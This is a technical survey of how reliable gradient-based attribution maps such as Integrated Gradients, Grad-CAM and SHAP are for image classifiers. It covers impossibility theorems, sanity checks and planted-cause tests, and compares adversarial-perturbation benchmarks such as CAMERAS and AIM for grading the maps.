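An adversarial patch has a known location, which researchers can check a map against. Most attacks have no such location, so the interpretability score, Adversarial Saliency Efficiency and attribution alignment all use a gradient-based map as the reference. Any error in that map becomes an error in the score. Researchers have tested these maps with proofs and experiments since 2017, and every common kind fails at least one test, though different kinds rarely fail the same one.

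### Logit gradients can change when predictions do not

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount $g$ to every logit leaves each probability as it was:

$$\frac{e^{Z_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{Z_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{Z_j}} = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that $g$ can be any function of the image. The probabilities still match for every image, but the gradient of each logit becomes

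$$\nabla_x\big(Z_i(x)+g(x)\big) = \nabla_x Z_i(x) + \nabla_x g(x).$$

Since $g$ is arbitrary, two networks that make identical predictions on every image can have completely different gradient maps for the same class.

For example, suppose a model takes two pixels as input and computes a "dog" logit of $3x_1$ and a "cat" logit of $x_1$. Only the first pixel affects the prediction. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes the gradient of the dog logit from $(3, 0)$ to $(3, 10)$, so the map now ranks the second pixel highest, although it still has no effect on the prediction. The gradient of the difference between the two logits is $(2, 0)$ in both versions.

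The problem affects plain gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM when they explain a single logit, as they usually do. It also affects the original adversarial saliency map, but not Carlini and Wagner's version, which uses probabilities. Gu and Tresp subtract one class's map from another's, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because they first divide each map by its own total, so the part common to both no longer cancels.

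Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG19 network so that its logit-based Grad-CAM maps highlighted the upper left corner of every example photograph. The network's probabilities, and the Grad-CAM maps based on them, did not change. Attribution alignment measured with the logit-based maps would be high for almost any two images, including a real image and a failed reconstruction of it.

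These examples were constructed deliberately, so they show that a logit map can be wrong but not how wrong it usually is. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, since the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs near an image but very different logit gradients.

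Yet gradient maps of ordinary networks often mark the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. The logit's gradient would then mark the pixels that make a bird look more like a bird, whether or not they help the network tell one kind of bird from another.

Switching to probabilities can make the map of a confident prediction mostly noise, because the slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its logit, with the other logits fixed, is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% confident. Gradients of the loss have the same weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret add that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can change its gradient greatly. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

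Experiments don't settle whether to compute attribution maps from probabilities or logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests maps on networks with a planted trigger. Methods in the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities, methods like Integrated Gradients did better with logits, and the results for plain gradients varied.

Integrated Gradients maps can also change with how an image is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give the same answers on MNIST, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradient maps are identical. With a baseline of all zeros, their Integrated Gradients maps differ, because zero means black for one network and white for the other. Using a black image as the baseline for both removes the difference.

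### What Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can show how a model's output would change if certain features changed, which is what an attacker wants to know about pixels. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete (its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline) and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

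The theorem also has two conditions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the small range of feature values that the question is about, as a black image usually does. Second, the set of models considered must be rich enough to combine any behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this second condition.

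Suppose that a user has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "raising this pixel raises the score" and "raising this pixel lowers the score", and sees only the attribution. Specificity is the rate at which the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the rate at which the user rejects it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any decision rule,

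$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no help at all.

Two models with a single input show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises with slope 1.5 until $x = 0.8$, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls with slope −1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. Increasing the input slightly raises A's output and lowers B's, but no rule based on the attribution can distinguish the models because it is the same for both. The plain gradient at $x = 1$ does distinguish them, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

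The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues proved do answer such questions for sufficiently small changes. How small depends on the network, so the proof doesn't guarantee this for a perturbation of 8/255. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM either, because Grad-CAM isn't complete. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than the theorem itself.

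The theorem is also about the worst case, so a method could fail on contrived models but work on most others. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined average behavior over a very simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. The sign of a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time for a certain range of baselines.

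They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). The task was to predict from a feature's attribution whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

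The image result is limited evidence against saliency maps because it tested single pixels, each changed by up to 10% of its range, and one pixel rarely matters much to a classifier. A map could fail this test and still identify the right region. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features, so the worst case applies to regions too.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because nobody should expect a list of scores to describe a highly non-linear model. But the models in the proof are fairly simple, and Model B above has only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* also presents its own impossibility result, for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues for attributing predictions to groups of features instead of individual features.

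Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in a feature more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the input. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so this isn't practical for every pixel of a photograph.

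### Maps that ignore the network

A map that explains a network should change when the network's weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They did this with an Inception V3 network for ImageNet and smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

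Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. This weakens some of the evidence on whether attacks change maps, since Kotyan and Vargas made their gradient maps with Guided Backpropagation.

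The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With signed scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Integrated Gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black, so an MNIST digit stands out from its background whatever the network has learned.

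Grad-CAM's pass also has an exception. When Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity by SSIM on Inception V3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed very similar to the originals, as did those of the two methods that failed. SSIM may be high for almost any two coarse, smooth maps. Chakraborty and colleagues used SSIM to compare Grad-CAM maps before and after an attack, so part of the similarity they found may have nothing to do with the network.

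*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. If a photograph contains one object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it because nothing else is there. The paper uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so both passed the test. Guided backpropagation therefore responds to training in some settings, and the original test can't show that it never does.

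Passing the weight-randomisation test is only weak evidence that a map is correct. The map for the two-pixel model with $10x_2$ added to both logits would pass, because randomising the model's weights would change it, but it is wrong about which pixel matters.

Boopathy and colleagues found the opposite problem on MNIST, where the maps changed a great deal while the prediction stayed the same. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is now well documented that changes to an input or a model can produce almost any attribution map while barely affecting the prediction.

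### Planted causes

Researchers can also train a network so that they know in advance what it must be using. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of easily confused bird species and labeled them at random, so the birds could not help predict the label. They then altered part of each positively labeled photograph by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that ignored the alteration would be right half the time on average, so one with over 95% accuracy had to be using it.

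They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, and 70 passed 95%. The share of the map inside the altered region should then have been close to 100%, whatever the region's size. None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A uniform map would score 40%, so SHAP was a little under halfway from chance to a perfect score.

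One defense of the maps is that accuracy doesn't fully determine what a network responds to. A network could classify by the watermark and still react slightly to feathers, without this reaction ever changing a label. A gradient map that gave the feathers some weight would then be correct. This could explain a modest shortfall, but hardly one of 31%, and the other methods did worse.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the maps were better at marking a watermark that was present than one that was absent, although a missing watermark was equally good evidence for the negative label. An attack that works mainly by removing evidence for the true label may therefore be hard to see in a map. When they varied how visible the alterations were, SHAP became better at finding watermarks as they became more visible, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. Adversarial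 perturbations are often close to invisible, so success with an obvious watermark is poor evidence that a map can locate them.

### Regions that cannot have mattered

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested whether attribution methods highlight regions that can't influence the score being explained. They put four photographs in a two-by-two grid, but passed each one through the network separately and gave it its own classification head. The score for the top-left photograph then can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is an error. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

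Earlier tests, including one by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) on whether input gradients highlight discriminative features, also used grids. Rao and colleagues object that the network can use every photograph in an ordinary grid. If two photographs show dogs, the second may add to the score for the first one's class, so a map that marks both could be correct.

Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect on the disconnected grids of VGG11 and ResNet18. This was guaranteed because a pixel with no connection to a score has zero gradient. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one could have affected the score.

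The error comes from the averaging step in Grad-CAM. Suppose a feature map has four cells, with a value of 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the others. The model's score depends only on the top-left cell, where the gradient is 1. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 0.25 and applies it to every cell, so the map gives both cells $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. Multiplying each value by its own gradient correctly gives 4 for the top-left cell and 0 for the bottom-right. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradients, avoided the error.

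In networks with the structure that CAM requires, such as ResNets, the slope is the same in every cell, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The original VGG networks have fully connected layers that treat each position differently, so Grad-CAM can highlight a region that had little to do with the score. Gong and colleagues used Grad-CAM on VGG16 and VGG19 as well as on ResNets, and their VGG maps could contain this error for both a real image and its reconstruction.

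The gradient methods' near-perfect result does not make them good guides to the connected parts of an image. Rao and colleagues also tested them on ordinary grids of photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Gradient-based maps computed at the input were nearly as likely to mark the wrong photograph as the right one. Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when it was applied to the last convolutional layer instead. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in other comparisons may therefore come from being applied at a late layer, which leaves only a small part of the network to explain.

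Blurring the input-level map helped too. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients smoothed over a 257-pixel window located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM. Smoothing a simpler method, input times gradient, worked on VGG11 but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers. The best way to process a map thus depends on the network's architecture.

### Tidier maps from robust networks

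Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, tends to make a network's gradient maps sparser and more like the object in the photograph. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* cites Etmann and colleagues (2019) among those who observed this. The observation does not by itself show that robust networks make better references for scoring attacks.

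A linear model suggests why the gradient comes to resemble the image. If the model chooses between two classes by the sign of $w\cdot x$, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has the length

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. For an image of length 10, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1 if the cosine is 0.1 and of length 5 if it is 0.5. Making the model harder to attack therefore means turning its gradient towards the image. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so the relation holds only roughly.

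Sparsity comes instead from the penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the most that the score can change, for small $\epsilon$, is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\nabla f\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|\nabla f\|_1.$$

The gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ have the same Euclidean length, but their absolute values sum to 7 and 5. Training against this attacker so favours the second, which is zero at one pixel. Training against an attacker limited by Euclidean length would favour neither. The sparse map therefore results partly from the limit the researchers put on the attack.

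The 2026 paper proves a version of this for two-layer networks. As the amount of data and the network width grow, and the perturbation limit and weight penalty shrink to zero at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. If several classifiers achieve this loss, training selects one that minimises the average of $\|\nabla f\|_1$ plus a measure of complexity. The training objective in the theorem is identical to adversarial training only for certain losses. In the experiments, adversarially trained networks also had smaller and sparser gradients.

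Both explanations concern the network's actual gradient, so the tidy map of a robust network and the noisy map of an ordinary one are equally accurate records of their own networks' gradients. But robust training changes the network, so the tidy map is no evidence about the ordinary one. A network may also have a tidy gradient without relying on the features a person would expect.

An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret shows that a model with cleaner gradient maps is not necessarily more accurate. They trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ordinary version was 78.0% accurate. A version with a penalty on large gradients had cleaner maps and was 76.6% accurate. A third version, trained to make its logits reflect how typical an image is, also had cleaner maps but was 72.2% accurate. A fourth, trained to do the opposite, had the noisiest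 maps but was 74.9% accurate.

Srinivas and Fleuret then used the maps from all four networks to explain the ordinary one. They replaced the pixels ranked lowest in each map with the image's average value and measured how accurately the ordinary network classified the resulting images. It stayed more accurate when the maps came from the two tidier networks than when they were its own. They conclude that the maps from those two networks explain the ordinary network better.

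Alternatively, the test may reward any map that finds the object. A map borrowed from another network contains no information about patterns that only the ordinary network has learned. If only the ordinary network had learned to use a watermark in the corner, the borrowed map would miss it but could still do well on photographs without a watermark. An attack may exploit such a pattern, so a tidy map from another network is a risky reference for it.

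### An audit of maps for an AI-image detector

In a large audit, *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested many of these maps with the same controls. They built a detector of AI-generated photographs in online product reviews and asked whether an attribution map could serve as evidence for its verdicts. They blurred regions of each photograph in the order given by a map and recorded the average drop in the detector's score. To pass, a map had to produce a larger drop than a random map, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero.

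In a classifier with many classes, a shift common to all logits can change the map without changing the prediction. The detector has only one logit, so it avoids this source of error.

Of the 17 maps, 12 beat the random map on 200 photographs with a local AI edit, and 8 beat it on 60 fully generated images. If all 17 were no better than random, on average fewer than one would pass each test by chance. The table shows a selection of the maps. Its last column measures how well each map ranks the pixels of the edited region above the rest, where 1 is perfect.

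| Map | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, generated images | Match with the edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 | 0.360 |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 | +0.069 | 0.197 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.180 |
| Layer-CAM | +0.025 (unclear) | +0.015 (unclear) | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (unclear) | −0.042 | 0.112 |
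| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (unclear) | −0.016 (unclear) | 0.183 |
| Fixed central map | +0.037 (unclear) | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Random map | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

"Unclear" means the interval includes zero. Attention rollout traces how a transformer, the type of network this detector uses, passes information between parts of the image.

Occlusion has an advantage here because it measures importance in nearly the same way as the test. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed without this advantage, so gradients contain some information about what changes the detector's score. No version of Grad-CAM passed on either set. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and Kuturin and colleagues note that adapting it to a transformer involves several choices that change the map. This result may therefore not apply to the ResNet and VGG networks in most attack studies.

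Maps that passed the blurring test were often poor at locating the edit. Integrated Gradients passed the test on both sets but matched the edited region barely better than a random map. The fixed central map, which depends on neither the photograph nor the detector, matched the region far better than either gradient method but failed the blurring test. An experimenter who chose a reference map by its overlap with the edited region would therefore have picked one with no information about the detector.

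The edited regions are an imperfect ground truth. With one of the three generators, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region it was supposed to edit. The detector also recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake, so most of the maps were for a verdict of "real".

Two further findings limit how far the ranking generalises. On an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat the random one. On that version, filling the removed regions with an average colour instead of a blur also reversed the result for a whole family of maps that Kuturin and colleagues had designed. They did not repeat this check on the final detector, so its ranking is based only on blurring.

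## Using adversarial perturbations to grade attribution maps

Kuturin and colleagues found that the result of a pixel-removal test depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Several groups therefore grade attribution maps with adversarial perturbations, which can change a network's answer while barely changing the image. This approach avoids most of the damage from blanking pixels, but it tends to measure how strongly the network reacts to small changes at a pixel, which can differ from how much that pixel contributed to the decision.

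### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test blacks out an image a few pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability of the class after each step. The insertion test starts from a black or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the resulting probability curve. A good map should have a low deletion score, because the probability falls early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early.

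Sundararajan and colleagues' objection applies to both tests. The network may assign a low probability because the altered image is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) points out that a network could even mistake the black pixels for another object.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, show how large this effect can be. They blacked out between 5% and 50% of the pixels and measured the drop in the classifiers' accuracy as a share of the drop when the whole image is black. The average was 76.2% when they blacked out pixels in Grad-CAM's order and 76.3% when they used a random order. A random order scatters the black pixels over the whole image, which probably does more damage than blacking out one compact region of the same area.

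Blacking out pixels also changes bright ones much more than dark ones, as Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. In their example, blacking out part of a dark dog changes almost nothing. A map can therefore score well by assigning the dog low importance.

No single replacement is neutral, even for a linear model. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.1 and 0.9 and weights of 4 and 1. Blacking them out lowers the score by 0.4 and 0.9, so the test favours a map that ranks the 0.9 pixel higher. Adding the same amount of noise to each pixel changes the score four times as much for the 0.1 pixel, so the test then favours the opposite ranking. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for linear models, Integrated Gradients and occlusion get the best possible deletion score when the replacement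 is black, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad get it when the replacement is added uniform noise.

In experiments on a ResNet-50, the ranking of attribution methods by deletion score changed considerably depending on what replaced the removed pixels. The ranking by insertion score was more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the images were far from the training data. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal, so unusual images may be a bigger problem for insertion.

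One remedy is to retrain the network on images with the marked pixels removed, so that images with missing pixels resemble its training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites a benchmark of this kind in which several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings. But the retrained network may rely on different pixels than the original network, which is the one the map is supposed to explain. Deletion and insertion tests remain common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, and uses two kinds of replacement for the missing pixels because the choice affects the result.

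### Undoing an attack pixel by pixel

An attacked image can replace the blanked one. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, proposed attacking a photograph and then restoring its original pixel values in the order given by the map. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the network's confidence in the true label should return quickly. The supplement to *CAMERAS* compares the area under the confidence curve with that of an ideal map, which would restore full confidence almost at once:

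$$\text{sanity score} = \frac{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{map}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}}.$$

If the network's confidence is 80% on the clean photograph and averages 60% while the pixels are being restored, the score is $(0.8-0.6)/0.8 = 0.25$. A lower score is better. The published examples cover the first 10% of the pixels.

CAMERAS is also the name of the attribution method that Jalwana and colleagues introduced. Like Grad-CAM, it combines feature maps and gradients, but it takes them from several enlarged copies of the image, which gives its maps finer detail. On the example images, confidence returned faster with CAMERAS maps than with Grad-CAM maps, but the supplement gives no average over a larger set.

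The comparison is also circular. To corrupt the images, Jalwana and colleagues used their own version of PGD, which minimises

$$J(x+\delta,\,t) + 50\,\|\delta\odot(1-M)\|_2,$$

where $t$ is the class that the network considered least likely and $M$ is the CAMERAS map. The second term penalises any change outside the region that CAMERAS marks. The perturbation therefore collects inside that region, and restoring pixels in CAMERAS's order removes the largest changes early. A version of the attack that used Grad-CAM's map might favour Grad-CAM in the same way.

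The guided attack provides some evidence for the map. On a ResNet-50, its perturbations were on average 56.5% smaller than those ordinary PGD needed to reach the same 99.99% confidence in the wrong label. So the marked pixels are useful to an attacker. Guiding the attack with other maps would show whether the pixels CAMERAS marks are more useful than theirs.

### The smallest possible attack

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid this circularity by changing every pixel equally. Their test has four steps:

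1. Use FGSM to raise or lower every colour value by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
2. Skip the image if this does not change the network's prediction.
3. Restore the original values in the order given by the map, highest-ranked pixels first.
4. Record the probability of the class as the pixels return, and compute the area under the curve. A higher area is better.

The perturbed image has nearly the same distribution of colours as the original. Deletion is an extreme case of the same procedure, because FGSM could turn the whole image black if every slope had the same sign and the limit were 255 instead of 1.

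Nieradzik and colleagues tested 16 maps on ImageNet photographs, pictures of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays, with five convolutional networks for each dataset, giving 15 combinations of dataset and network. Fourteen of the maps came from attribution methods. The other two, random noise and the output of an edge detector, were controls that don't depend on the network. A sound test should rank these two last. The table shows average scores for some of the maps.

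| Map | Perturbation test (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion into a blurred image (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.295 | 0.707 |
| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.293 | 0.638 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.321 | 0.772 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.495 | 0.273 | 0.794 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.488 | 0.295 | 0.712 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.310 | 0.786 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.332 | 0.564 |
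| Random noise | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.528 |

The perturbation test ranked random noise last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. Insertion into a blurred image ranked noise last in 12 combinations and the edge detector second to last in 12. Deletion ranked noise last in only two and the edge detector second to last in only three. On average, deletion scored noise above eight of the 14 real methods, including Grad-CAM.

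Nieradzik and colleagues also checked whether each test ranks the maps similarly across networks and datasets. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of maps, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. The perturbation test averaged 0.466, which means that two rankings agreed on about 73% of the pairs on average. The average was 0.432 for blurred insertion, 0.353 for insertion into a black image and 0.236 for deletion.

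The controls probably inflate this figure. Sixteen maps form 120 pairs, and 29 of those include at least one control. These 29 pairs always agree because the controls always finished in the same two places. If the reported figure includes them, the average $\tau$ among the 14 real methods is $(0.466\times120 - 29)/91$, or about 0.30. The controls could also explain the small lead over blurred insertion, which did not always rank them last.

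SmoothGrad came first on all three datasets when averaged over the networks, and plain gradients came second. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was the best map available, though they suggest Recipro-CAM or Grad-CAM++ where its noisy appearance is a problem. Blurred insertion was almost as consistent as the perturbation test, but it ranked plain gradients last among the 14 real methods. We therefore can't tell from consistency which test is right about gradients.

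Another argument for the test is that its curves are smooth. The probability held steady or rose in 96.7% of steps, compared with about 65% to 67% for the two insertion tests. This shows that the model responds predictably to the partly restored images, but not that the map found the right pixels. FGSM chooses every change to lower the probability, so undoing almost any of them should raise it, whatever order the pixels return in.

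### Adversarial Information Masking

Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), the method of Hsieh, Fang and Wei, instead starts from the clean input and replaces a growing share of it with values from an attacked copy. The attack is ten steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit chosen so that fully attacked inputs reduce the network's accuracy to about chance.

AIM does this twice for each map, replacing the highest-ranked features in one run and the lowest-ranked in the other. The main score is the average gap between the two accuracies:

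$$\text{ABC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{A_k^{\text{low}} - A_k^{\text{high}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

ABC stands for "area between curves", and $k$ runs over the shares of features replaced, up to half of the input. Suppose accuracy is 90% on clean images and 10% on fully attacked ones. If replacing the top fifth of features reduces accuracy to 40%, and replacing the bottom fifth reduces it to 80%, that step contributes $(80-40)/(90-10) = 0.5$. Any damage that would occur whichever fifth was replaced affects both runs, so the subtraction largely cancels it.

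The main control is to score random maps, which should get zero. Hsieh, Fang and Wei did this for AIM, for zero masking (setting features to zero) and for interpolation (filling them in from their surroundings). They used nine datasets, three each of images, sounds and EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Average scores for random maps never exceeded 0.003 with AIM, but reached 0.126 with zero masking, on short time windows of EEG, and 0.088 with interpolation, on audio spectrograms. On images, zero masking was as unbiased as AIM by this measure.

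The rankings for images were as follows, averaged over three datasets and three networks.

| Map | AIM | Interpolation | Zero masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.536 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.555 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.404 | 0.458 | 0.348 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.430 | 0.394 |
| Plain gradient | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.314 |
| Random map | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |

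SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranked first in AIM and Grad-CAM ranked first in the other two tests, but the margin in AIM was only 0.005, much smaller than the variation of about 0.1 between datasets and networks. In all three tests, the Grad-CAM family beat SmoothGrad and plain gradients on images.

This contradicts Nieradzik and colleagues, who also used gradient-based attacks and included the same three networks in their experiments. PGD alone doesn't explain the difference, because their ranking stayed the same when they replaced FGSM with PGD at the same limit of 1. The size of the perturbation could matter, as could the score, since accuracy changes only when the predicted label does, while probability also reflects smaller changes. Until someone varies these choices one at a time, we can't assume that either ranking holds for adversarial tests in general.

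The tests differ more on sound. For raw audio waveforms, Hsieh, Fang and Wei scored each attribution map using both its signed values and their absolute values.

| Map | AIM | Interpolation | Zero masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, signed | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Plain gradient, absolute | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 0.022 | 0.153 | 0.142 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.174 | 0.307 | 0.302 |
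| Random map | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

AIM favors the absolute gradient, while the other two tests favor the absolute values of Integrated Gradients. On spectrograms, the signed gradient scored highest of all the maps with interpolation (0.657) but no better than chance with AIM (0.003). Hsieh, Fang and Wei interpret this as evidence that absolute values describe the network's sensitivity better.

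The way the attack works could explain much of this result. Suppose two features have slopes of 3 and −3. The attack lowers one and raises the other, doing equal damage with each. A signed map ranks one of them highest and the other lowest, so both runs do the same damage. The gap between them is zero, so AIM would give the map a score of zero even if its signs were correct. However, for EEG frequency bands, the signed gradient scored highest on AIM, possibly because taking absolute values of a wave doubles its apparent frequency.

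Hsieh, Fang and Wei also checked whether the attribution methods rank in the same order when the highest-ranked features are replaced as when the lowest-ranked ones are. AIM was the most consistent of the three tests in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and feature type. With zero masking on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.62, so methods that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other. Interpolation was more consistent than AIM on all three ImageNet networks, but Hsieh, Fang and Wei caution that it may leave useful information in the image, which can itself make rankings agree.

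### Sensitivity and contribution

For a very small perturbation, the best possible map in Nieradzik and colleagues' test is the gradient itself. Near the original image, the loss is almost linear, so restoring pixel $i$ reduces it by about

$$\epsilon\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ik}}\right|,$$

where $k$ runs over the three colours. Restoring the pixels with the largest loss gradients first therefore recovers the class probability fastest. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the class, so its gradient is $-\nabla p/p$. A gradient map of the probability, with the colours summed, ranks the pixels in exactly this order. This is the same circularity that affects the interpretability score in a linear model.

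A real network is not linear over the whole step, so its slopes can change along the way. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.52, roughly twice the average length of the perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack in the StrAttack experiments. SmoothGrad's averaged slopes may predict the effect of the whole step better than the slope at a single point. This would explain why SmoothGrad narrowly beat the plain gradient, without implying that it better identifies what the decision was based on.

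A two-pixel example shows how sensitivity and contribution can come apart. Suppose a network computes the score

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 6\min(2x_1,\,1) + 2x_2$$

and answers "dog" if the score is above 3. The bright pixel $x_1$ raises the score until it reaches 0.5, after which making it brighter has no effect.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the image | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Contribution, compared with a black image | 6 | 1 |
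| Slope at the image | 0 | 2 |
| Drop in score from an FGSM step of 1/255 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Score after blacking out this pixel | 1 ("not dog") | 6 ("dog") |

The network classifies the image as "dog" because of $x_1$, which supplies 6 of the 7 points. But the attack changes the score only through $x_2$, and restoring $x_2$ returns the score to its original value. The perturbation test therefore gives a perfect grade to the gradient map, which ranks $x_2$ first, and penalises Integrated Gradients, which ranks $x_1$ first. PGD would not help, because the slope at $x_1$ stays at zero until the pixel has fallen to 0.5. No attack with a limit below 0.4 could change the score through $x_1$.

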